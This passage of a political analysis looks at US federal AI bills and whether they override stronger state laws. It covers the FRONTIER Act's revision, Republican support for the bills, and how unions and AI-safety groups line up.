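Labor and AI-safety groups agree most clearly that federal law should not override stronger state laws. The unions asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling" on AI at work, and the safety groups also asked for "a strong floor" in their letter. All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced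 AI* (2026). The revised version dropped that aim. Both groups got what they had asked for, though they can't take all the credit, because the Democrats won the midterms between the two versions.

It may have reduced Republican support. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the first version, is not formally backing the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three, with one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

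The unions will be in an awkward position in January. A safety bill is more likely to pass than either of Sanders's bills, and none of the three would halt construction, so the building trades have little reason to fight it. The AFL-CIO could try to add a few worker protections, such as a duty to tell employees when software is monitoring them. AI-risk advocates would then have to decide whether those protections were worth losing Republican votes, and unions whether to support a bill without them.
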